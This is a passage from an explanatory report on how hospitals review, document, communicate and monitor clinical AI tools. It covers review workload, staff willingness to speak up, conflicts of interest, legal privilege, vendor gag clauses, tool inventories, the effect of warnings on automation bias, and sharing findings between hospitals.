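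Reviewing every tool this way may take more time than busy clinicians have. If nine reviewers each spend 45 minutes reading and rating and another 30 minutes in discussion, one review takes more than 11 hours of staff time. Inova Health reports about a dozen new AI features a month, and reviewing all of them would take about 135 hours a month.

A hospital can reserve the full procedure for high-risk uses, such as alerts that change treatment or tools that several departments share. If two of the 12 requests are high-risk and two reviewers independently rate each of the other ten, the total falls to about 38 hours. The two reviewers would refer a tool to the full group if their ratings differed widely. Research on mammograms supports this division. Radiology Business' *Collective intelligence* reports that the improvement from adding readers levelled off at about nine, and that Wolf and his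 colleagues thought two might be enough for clear mammograms.

Skipping the meeting when reviewers already agree is risky in a hidden profile, where they agree only because nobody has seen the whole picture. Two emergency physicians could both rate the sepsis alert 8 for the surgical wards and never learn about the night shift. Before skipping the meeting, reviewers should at least have a few written lines from every department that will use the tool.

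## What allows staff to speak openly

Written comments from every department help only if staff feel free to write what they know. The surgical nurse may keep quiet about the night shift if the surgeon who asked for the sepsis alert will read her comment. The IT specialist may have spent a year installing the alert and want it to succeed. The hospital's lawyer may advise both of them to put nothing in writing, and the seller's contract may forbid the hospital from discussing the alert's faults with outsiders.

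### Rank

Researchers use the term psychological safety for a state of low interpersonal risk, in which people feel able to ask questions, request help and admit mistakes. *Speaking Up and Taking Action* explains that hospitals especially need it because their staff work in a hierarchy and belong to many professions, both of which make speaking up harder.

*Testing the association between the enabling and enacting factors of patient safety* compared three conditions that might support a culture of safety: backing from supervisors, backing from hospital management, and psychological safety. Only psychological safety was linked to all four behaviours studied, which were exchanging information at handoffs, teamwork, intending to report errors, and not withholding concerns. These are associations, so a well-run ward might produce both psychological safety and the behaviours. The study also measured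 whether staff intended to report errors, rather than whether they did.

There is much less evidence on whether patients come to less harm when staff feel psychologically safe. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) searched eight databases for quantitative studies relating psychological safety to objective patient safety outcomes, and included only nine papers.

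The listener's sense of safety matters as well as the speaker's. *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe* (Weiss, Morrison and Szyld, 2023) describes a randomized experiment in which emergency nurses and physicians evaluated a nurse who either did or did not speak up. The researchers expected participants to value the nurse's contribution more when they felt psychologically safe, and the paper's full title reports such an effect. Encouraging the surgical nurse to talk is therefore not enough, because the surgeon also has to feel safe enough to hear that the alert he asked for does not work on her ward without taking it as an attack.

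Managers' everyday reactions affect how openly staff speak. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, lists rigid hierarchies, fear of punishment, bullying and lack of feedback among the things that make nurses less willing to speak up. It also finds that how a manager responds to questions and mistakes is central to whether nurses consider speaking up safe and worthwhile.

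Little of this research concerns AI. An exception is *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, which studied nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025 and included team psychological safety among its factors. It examined what nurses said they intended to do, at one hospital and at one time, so it cannot show whether nurses in psychologically safer teams override the right alerts.

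*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* surveyed 36 US medical research centres and found that nurses also took part in decisions on generative AI significantly less than senior leaders, researchers or IT staff. Senior leaders took part at 94.4% of the centres. Some centres answered together with their affiliated hospital, but fifteen answered only for their research programme, so participation inside hospitals may differ.

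In 2025 the National Academy of Medicine, which advises on US health policy, published a code of conduct for AI that refers to "clinicians" and the "workforce" but does not name nurses. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, criticize this omission and recommend protected time for nurse leaders to sit on governance committees, training in how AI works, and access to models' inputs and outputs. Without protected time, a nurse who attends a 90-minute meeting leaves her patients to colleagues and may feel she has to justify her absence.

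Cary and colleagues cite the poor accuracy of the original Epic sepsis model as evidence that patients may be harmed when developers overlook how wards work. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the Michigan study measured the model's accuracy and did not examine who helped design it. They acknowledge that few studies have compared tools designed with and without nurses, and they call for local trials, such as ones in which wards adopt a tool in stages.

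Anonymous ratings give a junior reviewer only limited protection, because on a committee of nine everybody will know who wrote the comment about night staffing on the surgical ward. The ward's nurses could instead agree on a short written statement, so that their colleague speaks for twenty people. The hospital should also decide in advance what happens to a nurse who disagrees with a tool. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends procedures that let nurses report a suspected malfunction or override a wrong recommendation without fear for their careers, and says nurses should not bear sole responsibility for the system's limitations. A nurse who expects blame both for following a bad alert and for ignoring a good one has good reason to keep quiet about both.

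### People with a stake in the tool

Some reviewers will have built, bought or championed the tool they are judging. A few may have a financial interest, such as shares in the seller or consulting fees. More often their reputation is at stake, as when a physician has told her department that an alert will save lives, or an executive has defended a tool's price to the board.

US federal law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to physicians, so hospitals can look these payments up. A company generally does not have to report payments if it sells only software that is not regulated as a medical device, which includes many ambient scribes. Hospitals therefore have to ask reviewers directly whether such companies have paid them.

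Hospitals can adapt the conflict-of-interest rules they already use for research and purchasing. No one appears to have tested such rules on AI review bodies, so the following version rests on reasoning alone:

- **Disclosure.** Before each meeting, members declare any payments, shares or research funding from the seller, and say whether they helped to build, choose or install the tool.
- **Recusal.** A member with a significant interest presents the facts, answers questions, and leaves before the others discuss and vote.
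- **An independent chair.** The person who runs the meeting neither owns the tool nor has a target for how many tools the hospital adopts.

A member who is recused over a conflict of interest can still tell the group what they know, which is often more than anyone else does. Disclosure alone is weaker, because the others may not know how far to discount the opinion of a colleague who advises the seller. A chief digital officer who chairs the committee, as at Yale New Haven Health, brings expertise. But if an executive's job includes expanding the use of digital tools, the hospital would do better to have someone else chair the meeting that decides whether to withdraw one.

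Voting rules change how much a conflict matters. Michigan Medicine requires unanimous approval, so one enthusiast cannot get a tool approved over colleagues' objections. But if a hospital also required a unanimous vote to withdraw a tool, a single supporter could keep a failing one in use.

Executives on a panel have also recommended including a sceptic. *AI NOW Panelists Offer Advice on Creating a Governance Committee* (Wicklund, 2024) reports that Jason Hill of Ochsner Health, a Louisiana health system, advised a committee of seven to 12 members that includes "a little bit of a contrarian". Marc Paradis of Northwell Holdings, part of a New York health system, preferred a rotating "10th person", with members taking turns to look for flaws in the proposal.

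Rotating the role of sceptic particularly helps junior staff, since a pharmacist who objects because it is her turn takes less personal risk. It also keeps the others from dismissing one colleague as the person who always says no. However, a sceptic who has never worked on a surgical ward cannot be expected to know that nobody checks alerts there at night, so the role should supplement the questions to each department, not replace them.

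*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that patients and clinicians should be able to challenge important decisions made with AI, and that people outside the team that deployed the tool should review unresolved concerns. For the surgical nurse, this could mean being able to take a concern directly to the hospital's patient safety committee.

### How US law protects a review

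A physician who admits in a meeting that he did not read the AI's draft may wonder whether a patient's lawyer could quote him. US states address this with peer review privilege, a legal rule that keeps the proceedings of committees reviewing medical care out of malpractice cases. Its scope varies by state, and federal courts often decline to apply it to claims under federal law. Legislators wrote many of the state statutes with committees of physicians in mind, so a group that includes IT staff and examines software might not qualify. Having a seller's representative at its meetings could weaken the group's claim further.

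The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added a national form of protection. To use it, a hospital sets up a patient safety evaluation system, a defined process for collecting and analysing safety information to send to a patient safety organization. Patient safety organizations are outside bodies, listed by the federal government, that study such information from many providers. Material the hospital develops in this process becomes "patient safety work product". Courts generally cannot admit this material as evidence or order the hospital to hand it over. Mui and colleagues say material from an AI morbidity and mortality review "may" receive this protection if the review takes place within a qualifying system.

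The Act covers the analysis of an event but not the ordinary records of it. In the methotrexate case, the division would look roughly like this:

| Material | Protection under the 2005 Act |
|---|---|
| The prescription and blood tests in the patient's record | None |
| The AI tool's routine log of the question and answer | Probably none, because it exists separately from the review |
| A report that state law requires the hospital to file | Generally none |
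| The pharmacist's comments at the review meeting | Yes, if the meeting is part of the evaluation system |
| An analysis of causes prepared for the patient safety organization | Yes |

A court can still order a hospital to hand over the log if a copy is attached to the analysis. State law can also narrow the protection. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not protect incident reports that Florida requires hospitals to keep. A chair therefore cannot truthfully promise staff that everything they say or write will stay confidential.

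### England's approach

England has no general equivalent of peer review privilege. A hospital there can withhold confidential legal advice and documents it created mainly to prepare for litigation. Most safety reviews are done mainly to learn from the event, so a court can usually order the hospital to disclose them.

English law instead puts more weight on telling the patient. Since 2014, NHS hospitals have had a statutory duty of candour. When an unexpected event in a patient's care appears to have caused death or significant harm, the hospital must tell the patient or family as soon as it reasonably can, apologize, and follow up in writing. The apology does not by itself admit liability. The duty generally does not cover near misses.

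Under the Health and Care Act 2022, England's national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, may not normally reveal what witnesses have told it, although the High Court can order disclosure. It takes on only a small number of investigations, and hospitals' own meetings have no such protection.

Even so, nearly all UK hospitals hold the radiology learning meetings described earlier, so such meetings evidently don't require privilege. Radiologists might still speak more frankly, or write down more, if no court could ask for the minutes.

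### What patients and other hospitals should hear

The argument for protecting these discussions is that a physician who fears a lawsuit will not explain their reasoning, and the hospital will then correct the wrong thing. The objection is that the injured patient has the strongest claim to know what happened, and a hospital could use confidentiality to hide a fault it had known about for months.

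The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by separating facts from deliberations. If the woman in the methotrexate case had taken the drug daily, her physician could have told her that the label and the AI tool had both given the wrong schedule, what the error might have done to her, and what the clinic had changed. All of this is in ordinary records or in the new ordering rule. The hospital could still keep confidential who argued for which cause at the meeting. The patient would have to trust that the hospital's account was complete, which is a good reason to let someone outside the tool's team check it.

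Confidentiality can return when a lawsuit settles. Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told CAP Today's *Newsbytes* that any settlement involving medical software will include a nondisclosure clause. He said the hospital, the physician and the seller all want to avoid publicity, and the patient or widow signs as part of the award. Other hospitals with the same software learn nothing from the case.

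The 2005 Act allows hospitals to share protected material once they remove everything that identifies patients, staff and institutions, but unauthorized disclosure of identifiable material can lead to a fine. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against sharing anything. Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider safe harbours, rules that would shield hospitals from liability when they share information about AI safety events.

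### The seller's contract

Contracts for hospital software have also often limited what a hospital may tell others about a product's faults, through nondisclosure clauses that critics call gag clauses. A hold-harmless clause shifts liability from the seller to the hospital. A contract may contain both, which leaves the hospital liable for harm caused by faults it is restricted from disclosing.

Koppel and Kreda (2009) brought these clauses to wide attention in *JAMA*. In the summary published by Penn Medicine, they write that sellers relied on the doctrine of the "learned intermediary", which presumes that clinicians can spot and correct software errors. One trauma team noticed that a program was miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls, but the hospital would have been responsible if the team had missed it. Other programs mixed up kilograms and pounds when calculating doses, or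 removed warnings about fatal drug allergies.

Koppel and Kreda also objected that most contracts prohibited hospitals from disclosing such problems, even to other customers with the same software. They accepted that sellers should not be liable for misuse or for medical circumstances nobody could have foreseen. Their proposed remedies included giving the organizations that inspect hospitals more power over contract terms and changing the law to make disclosure easier.

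Nobody could say exactly how common the clauses were, because the contracts were confidential. One laboratory software company told CAP Today that its hold-harmless clauses were justified and usual across the information technology industry. In 2015 Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts from New York City, California and Florida with six of the biggest sellers of electronic records. All but one contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public, according to the excerpt in Naked Capitalism's *Electronic Health Records Vendors Use Gag Clauses to Hide Lethal Bugs* (2015). The contracts are not a representative sample, but they did involve the largest companies. Some sellers also treated their restrictions as secret. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* quotes a medical informatics chief who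 was not allowed to share his seller's document on the limits to publishing screenshots.

### What the Cures Act changed

Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The rule implementing it, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, applies to developers of certified health software, mainly electronic health records. They may not restrict communication about their software's usability, security, exchange of data with other systems, or users' experiences, among other subjects. They may not enforce existing clauses that do so, and they must remove those clauses when a contract is next renewed or changed. ModMed, one such developer, tells its customers in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* that it will not enforce such terms.

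How much a hospital may say depends on whom it tells. If the sepsis alert is part of a certified record system and misses cases, the hospital can report the hazard to a government agency, an accreditor such as the Joint Commission, or a patient safety organization, and the seller may not restrict the report, even if it contains confidential information. The hospital can also tell other hospitals how the alert performed on the wards, but in that case the seller may restrict details of parts that users do not see, which could include how the model calculates its score. The seller may also limit screenshots to the number needed to make the point, and restrict the sharing of anything the hospital learned solely by helping to test a product before its release.

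The rule's largest gap is its scope. *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), a guide from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), says the rule covers developers' practices only "with respect to certified health IT". An ambient scribe from a start-up with no certified products falls outside the rule, as would a general-purpose chatbot.

A newer federal rule makes contracts more important. Certified developers have had to support a kind of "model card" for predictive AI, describing how it was developed and tested. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC is removing this requirement from December 28, 2026, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* says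 ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. A review body would read a model card closely even if busy clinicians did not. The ban on gag clauses appears to stand, since ASTP/ONC's summary of the proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, does not list it among the related changes.

### AI contracts in 2025 and 2026

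It is unclear whether current AI contracts still contain gag clauses. No survey of them appears to exist, and the confidentiality that hid the earlier clauses would also hide these. There is better evidence on liability. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that broad disclaimers by sellers are standard and that in most states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation used in a patient's care. *Regulating the drafting fiction* describes official Ontario guidance that warns buyers of AI scribes to be cautious if the seller disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually high-risk.

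A seller can also keep a hospital silent without a gag clause, by holding the information the hospital would need. Alaap Shah, a lawyer who advises health systems, says in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* that developers often have the logs and performance data needed to explain a failure. In England, *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals* reports that one NHS trust refused to answer questions about its digital sepsis alerts, saying an answer could harm its supplier's commercial interests. Another trust named the scoring system its software used but did not know the exact algorithm.

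A hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends terms that give hospitals notice of important changes, access to version histories and audit logs, audits by independent reviewers, and the right to pause the tool. It accepts proportionate confidentiality and does not ask for the full source code. A hospital could also add a sentence extending the Cures Act's protections to the AI tool, even if the tool is not certified. A small hospital may not be able to get these terms from a large seller, but it will at least know before it buys what the contract would prevent it from saying.

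### Unapproved tools as a test of openness

Suppose a nurse pastes a discharge summary into a consumer chatbot on her phone to get a plain-language version for the patient. If the chatbot leaves out a drug, the reviewers will probably find out only if she tells them, and to do that she would have to admit that she broke the rules.

The case for punishing her is serious. US privacy law generally forbids staff to give identifiable patient data to a company that has no agreement with the hospital to protect it. Nobody has tested the chatbot for this use, and the hospital has no log of its answers. If nothing happens to people who ignore the approval process, colleagues who wait months for an approved tool will feel foolish. For tools the hospital controls, Joyce and colleagues recommend retraining users as needed and removing access for serious misuse, but a hospital cannot remove access to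 a chatbot on a private phone.

One reason for leniency toward unapproved AI use is that punishment may stop staff from talking about it without ending it. Fear of punishment is among the reasons nurses give for staying silent. Another reason is that the review body can learn from unapproved use which jobs lack a good tool. *The Association Between Perceived Ability to Use Artificial Intelligence, Self-Reported Nursing Productivity*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia, suggests, as a hypothesis, that formal training and governance may be better than the informal use of consumer tools its participants appear to describe. It did not evaluate any particular system.

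Tolerating the chatbot also carries risks. If a ward manager knows about it and says nothing, other nurses will assume she approves, and its errors will reach more patients unchecked.

A hospital could promise not to discipline staff who report using an unreviewed AI tool and stop using it until the review is complete. It could reserve discipline for those who continue after a warning or conceal a harm. The hospital would still have to investigate a possible privacy breach and might have to inform the patients, and staff should know that before they come forward.

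Reviewers can check whether staff believe the promise by comparing an anonymous survey with the reports staff make under their own names. If 60 of 200 nurses say anonymously that they used an unapproved chatbot last month and only two have reported it openly, the promise is not working. If the numbers a year later are 50 and 30, use has hardly fallen, but the reviewers know far more about what the chatbot does on the wards. If a strict ban brings both numbers to zero, the nurses may have stopped using the chatbot or stopped trusting the survey.

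## How findings are recorded, passed on and kept current

Reporting and discussing a fault achieves little if the nurse on the next shift never hears what the reviewers decided. Their decision can also go out of date within weeks, because the seller may replace the software they tested. Reviewers can address both problems by writing in the tool record what staff in each department should do with the tool and when that advice expires.

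### What a useful finding contains

A finding should be specific enough for staff to act on and for later reviewers to check. A nurse who reads "Approved, but use with caution on surgical wards" does not know what to do differently when the alert goes off, and a reviewer a year later cannot tell which version the group tested or on how many patients. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes a fuller document that gives the approved population and any exclusions, the model's version, the data it needs, the alert threshold, the uncertainty in the results, the extra work the tool is likely to cause and its remaining limitations. The hospital also lists prohibited uses and the clinical owner, and keeps its own record of which version is running.

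Ngwu supports the proposal with a worked example rather than a trial, in which software reads electrocardiograms and flags patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly. Physicians may treat a flag as a reason to consider an ultrasound scan of the heart, but may not diagnose heart failure or start treatment on the flag alone.

A tool that several departments share needs separate evidence and instructions for each. The record below is an invented example, with counts based on the six-month silent trial of the sepsis alert described earlier.

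| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Sepsis alert, version 4.2, alert threshold 30 |
| Purpose | To prompt a check for sepsis in adults. The absence of an alert does not rule sepsis out. |
| Not approved for | Children and pregnant patients, whom the trial did not include |
| Evidence | Silent trial, January to June 2026 |
| Known faults | Erratic scores until the first blood count arrives, and false alerts in patients recovering normally from surgery |
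| Clinical owner | An emergency physician, with a surgical nurse as contact for the wards |
| Expires | March 31, 2027, or at once if the seller changes the version or the laboratory changes how it reports results |

| | Emergency department | Surgical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 12,000, of whom 600 had sepsis | 900, of whom 5 had sepsis |
| Sepsis cases caught | 480 | 4 |
| False alerts | 1,140 | 90 |
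| Share of alerts that were correct | 30% | 4% |
| Instruction | Examine the patient within 15 minutes of an alert. Never delay treatment because there is no alert. | The alert stays hidden. Check vital signs every four hours. If a patient arrives with an alert from the emergency department, look for a second sign of infection and call the surgeon on duty if you find one. |

The record gives counts because the alert's 80% sensitivity on the surgical ward is based on only five patients. The surgical instruction also covers patients who move between the departments, so that a nurse who never sees the alert on her own ward doesn't have to guess what it means in a transferred patient's chart.

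A record for an ambient scribe has the same fields but different checks. If reviewers have found that drafts sometimes record a father's illness as the patient's, they can require physicians to check the family history whenever a relative was in the room. A specific check like this shows physicians where to look, unlike a general instruction to review all drafts carefully.

### The hospital inventory

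Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep their AI tool records in a central, searchable inventory and require staff to register every clinical AI tool in it, so that fewer unknown tools enter patient care. They report that many health systems already have an inventory and often give clinicians, safety teams and managers access according to their roles. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a US surgical society, that hospitals have traditionally let individual departments acquire new technology, and that if departments acquire AI in the same way, nobody has a view of the risks across the whole hospital.

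One survey suggests that few hospitals have such an inventory, but the company that publicized it sells risk management software to hospitals. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, writes that 84% of US health systems have some form of AI steering committee but only 10% maintain an automated inventory of the tools they are running. These figures come from a Censinet press release, *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025). It announces a survey of 51 health care organizations by the CHIME Foundation, whose members are health IT companies and professional services firms. On another page, *Download the CHIME AI Adoption Survey*, Censinet calls the survey its own.

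The 10% in the press release is five organizations that use automated monitoring of their products to detect AI capabilities. The figure does not measure who keeps an inventory, so a hospital that updates a complete spreadsheet of its tools by hand every month would not be in the 10%. About half of the respondents find AI through "informal ad hoc discovery", and about half through sellers' release notes, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Even if the respondents were typical, five out of 51 is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 21%. Censinet also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that manual spreadsheets are not enough.

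Only 59% of the organizations in the survey had a formal, documented process requiring approval before they put an AI tool into use. At least a quarter therefore had a committee but no such process.

Another survey of hospital leaders covers inventories more directly. Advisory Board (2025) reports that 29% had implemented and enforced policies on model inventory, lineage (where a model and its data come from) and sign-offs, while 48% were still drafting their AI policies. According to the research firm's own release on Newswire, *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, 37% reported incomplete tracking of data inputs and model versions, and 33% said unclear ownership slowed their progress. These hospitals would struggle to fill in the first and sixth lines of the sepsis record. Neither survey gives the share of hospitals that keep a list of their AI tools.

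### Formularies and model cards

Hospitals already keep a similar inventory for drugs, called the formulary, which lists the drugs the hospital has approved. A committee that includes physicians and pharmacists decides what goes on it. The committee can restrict a drug instead of banning it, for example by allowing only infection specialists to order a certain antibiotic. Pharmacists and the ordering software then enforce the restriction, so a surgeon does not have to remember it. AI reviewers would do well to copy this enforcement, because a restriction that exists only in the inventory depends on staff looking it up.

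AI tools differ from drugs in two ways that limit the comparison. A seller can change an AI tool overnight and keep its name, whereas a 10 mg tablet will contain the same drug next year. Physicians also order drugs for one patient at a time, which gives the pharmacist a chance to object, but a sepsis alert runs on every patient in a department without anyone ordering it.

Model cards come from the developer. Davis traces them to a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, which also covered a model's known limitations. In 2020, researchers at Duke proposed a one-page version for clinicians called a "model facts" label, with sections for directions and warnings like those on a drug label. Reviewers might learn from such a document that the developer trained the sepsis model mainly on emergency patients, but not that 90 of the 94 alerts on their own surgical ward were false. They should therefore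 attach the card to the tool record rather than use it in place of the record.

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites a study in which clinicians wanted to know a diagnostic model's training data, limitations and design objectives before they looked at its predictions for individual patients. This finding seems to contradict the developers who told the US government that most clinical users ignore such information. Both could be right, since clinicians may want the information when they first encounter a tool but have no time to read it during a shift.

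### Getting a finding to the bedside

The simplest way to pass on a finding is to announce it. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences posts its AI policies online and emails them to staff, including each tool's approved uses and whether it may handle protected patient data, according to TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*. At Mass General Brigham, senior executives also visit clinicians to talk about new tools and hear their concerns. Announcements take little effort, but temporary nurses won't have read emails sent before they started.

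Annual training can also fall behind changes to a tool. In a survey the article cites, 65% of organizations said they trained employees every year in the safe development and use of AI. (The survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, sells help with AI compliance.) If the seller changes the sepsis alert in February and the next session is in November, staff will work with outdated instructions for nine months unless someone briefs them sooner.

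A warning on the screen reaches staff when they need it. Beside each alert, the hospital could display the share of alerts that were correct in that department and the check staff must make. However, staff may stop reading a message that appears every time.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts and requires nothing of the staff, but it also means the tool will miss more cases. The surgical ward could not choose a threshold from its own trial, because a setting that happened to suit five patients with sepsis might fail with the next five. Reviewers would need to choose the threshold using data from several similar wards, then test it on different patients.

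The hospital can also restrict who sees or uses a tool. In the invented record, the alert stays hidden on the surgical ward, which protects patients even if the nurse has never heard of the review. For high-risk tools, Joyce and colleagues suggest credentialing, which would require clinicians to show they are competent with the tool before using it.

Withdrawing a tool is the strongest measure and takes more work than switching off the software. IT staff have to find every place that uses the tool's output, such as handover sheets, standard order sets and other programs. Otherwise an old sepsis score, for example, may stay in a patient's chart and look current. The review body should keep the tool's record, mark it as withdrawn and include the reason. Anyone investigating an old case can then find out which version was running, and a department that later wants to buy the same tool can see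 why the hospital gave it up.

### Whether warnings change what clinicians do

Experiments give little reason to rely on warnings alone. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammography examinations using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Each breast had one suggestion, and 8 of the 30 were deliberately wrong. In one experiment, some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls and limitations of AI in diagnosis, while others watched one about its benefits, one about both, or no video. In another, the researchers varied how much explanation came with each suggestion. Radiologists followed both correct and incorrect suggestions, and neither the videos nor the explanations made much difference.

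This near-null result applies to a general warning, because the video was about AI as a whole and did not point out which mistakes this tool made. The groups were also small, with about 13 radiologists each if the researchers divided them evenly, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

More specific information about each case may help a little. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists assessing suspicious breast findings were 2.8% more accurate when they saw both how certain the algorithm was and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The heatmap alone did not help. Of the factors studied, the certainty level most influenced whether the radiologists changed their diagnosis. The evidence is weak because, judging by the paper's statistics, only about four radiologists took part.

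Extra information can also make a wrong output more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with the model.

| Situation | No cited source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support it |
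|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some of the difference may be because a convincing answer makes its sources look better too. Even so, reviewers should be careful about what they display next to an output. A list of abnormal laboratory results beside a false sepsis alert could easily influence a clinician more than a line of text advising caution.

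Clinicians can also lose too much trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes some in which trust fell sharply after people saw a tool make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. In two others, reliance stayed flat despite added explanations or better integration into the workflow. If the emergency department's screen listed every known fault of the sepsis alert, physicians might begin to ignore it, even though it catches 480 of 600 cases.

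None of these experiments tested a warning like the one in the sepsis record, with local counts and a single instruction. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists training on how reliable a tool is in specific situations as a possible remedy for automation bias, a sensible idea that still needs testing. Hospitals could adapt the design of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that randomized 72 physicians who evaluated six written cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's DecenTrialz entry, the nudge combined figures on the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. A hospital could use past sepsis alerts as its cases and count how often staff accept the false ones with and without the warning. Until there are good results, reviewers should hide or restrict a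 tool wherever a wrong output could seriously harm a patient, and use warnings for smaller risks.

### What reopens a finding

An expiry date catches slow changes, but some events should reopen a finding immediately. Ngwu lists these events as new software versions, altered data inputs, new devices, shifts in the patient population and redesigned workflows, and recommends a reassessment in proportion to the change.

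| Event | Example | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The seller replaces the model | Everything, starting with a new silent trial |
| New patient group | The surgical ward begins to admit transplant patients | Missed cases and false alerts among those patients |
| Changed data | The laboratory installs a new analyser | Scores before and after the change |
| Drift | Fewer than 15% of emergency alerts are correct for two months in a row | The cause, and then the threshold |
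| Cluster of reports | Three nurses report missed cases within a month | Those cases, and a sample of other patients who had no alert |
| New owner | The emergency physician leaves the hospital | Whether the successor has accepted the role and read the record |

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to reassign accountability whenever the people responsible change jobs, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists staff turnover among the problems that make AI oversight harder. A departure is easy to overlook because the record may still look complete when nobody is reading the monitoring figures.

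Departments differ greatly in how fast they can retest a tool. The emergency department in the example sees about 100 patients with sepsis a month. If a new version detected 80 of them, its true sensitivity would probably lie between 71% and 87%, so one month would be enough to notice a large drop. The surgical ward would need about 10 years to see 100 cases.

For the same reason, a rule that works in one department may fail in another. The 15% limit for drift in the table is half the emergency department's trial result. The surgical ward had only four correct alerts in six months, so in about half of all months it will have none and its share of correct alerts will be zero. Under the same rule, the ward would have a more than 90% chance of triggering the limit within a year even if nothing had changed. Reviewers could instead watch the ward's total number of alerts, which should be about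 16 a month. A jump to 35 would be very unlikely by chance, and analysts can count alerts without knowing who had sepsis.

Retesting also requires somewhere to run the new version before patients depend on it. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) surveyed just over two dozen health system leaders. Of these, 92% said they evaluate AI tools from outside companies before using them, but only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. The survey is tiny, and UPMC promotes its own testing platform on the same page. Hospitals without such an environment can ask the seller to run the new version silently alongside the old one, as long as the seller doesn't switch all its customers on the same day.

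### Exchange between hospitals

A fault too rare for one hospital to notice may be obvious when fifty hospitals share their findings. Joyce and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including user forums run by sellers such as Epic. The following table covers a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), two networks of health systems, and voluntary reporting to safety organizations.

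| Exchange | What hospitals contribute | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| ACR's National Radiology Data Registry | Outcome data from certain types of AI tools, sent automatically | Reports on each organization's own results, and the possibility of spotting wider trends |
| Health AI Partnership | Staff experience of choosing, installing and overseeing AI | Free guides to the decisions a hospital faces when it adopts a tool |
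| Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) | Shared practices, with plans for members to register their tools | Shared methods, and a planned registry of outcomes |
| Safety organizations such as ECRI | Accounts of single errors and near misses | Findings for the person who reported, and warnings to other hospitals |

The ACR registry comes closest to what a review body needs, because it collects data automatically rather than relying on someone to notice a failure. Joyce and colleagues say it can identify trends faster than a single organization could, but they give no figures on faults it has found. It also covers only radiology. If such a registry measures an AI tool's accuracy by whether the radiologist's report agrees with it, radiologists who accept wrong suggestions will make the tool look more accurate than it is.

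The Health AI Partnership and TRAIN, which Microsoft and a group of health systems announced in 2024, deal mainly with how to govern AI, and their material can help a hospital set up a review body. Neither appears to have published error rates for named products, so a surgical ward cannot look up how often its sepsis alert is wrong at other hospitals. Safety organizations receive reports on particular products, but they do not know how often hospitals used each product without problems.

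Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could share selected parts of their inventories directly. This would probably require compatible systems and a way for each hospital to control which data go to which partner. The records would also need to be comparable. If one hospital sends "sepsis alert, 30% of alerts correct" without the version, threshold, department and definition of sepsis, another hospital cannot use it. The legal limits on sharing discussed in the previous section also apply.

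### What a small hospital can borrow

Small hospitals would benefit most from exchanging findings. According to Advisory Board, they put a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets into AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. But other hospitals' data may not fit their patients. Healthcare Dive reports that 86% of hospitals in health systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, so a shared registry of predictive tools would probably contain data mostly on patients from larger systems.

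A small hospital can safely borrow anything that does not depend on its own patients and staff, such as a template for tool records, questions for the seller, contract terms and a list of faults found elsewhere. It should check for each of those faults locally. If another hospital reports that a sepsis alert gives erratic scores before the first blood count, a small hospital using the same alert should check how long its own laboratory takes to return blood counts at night.

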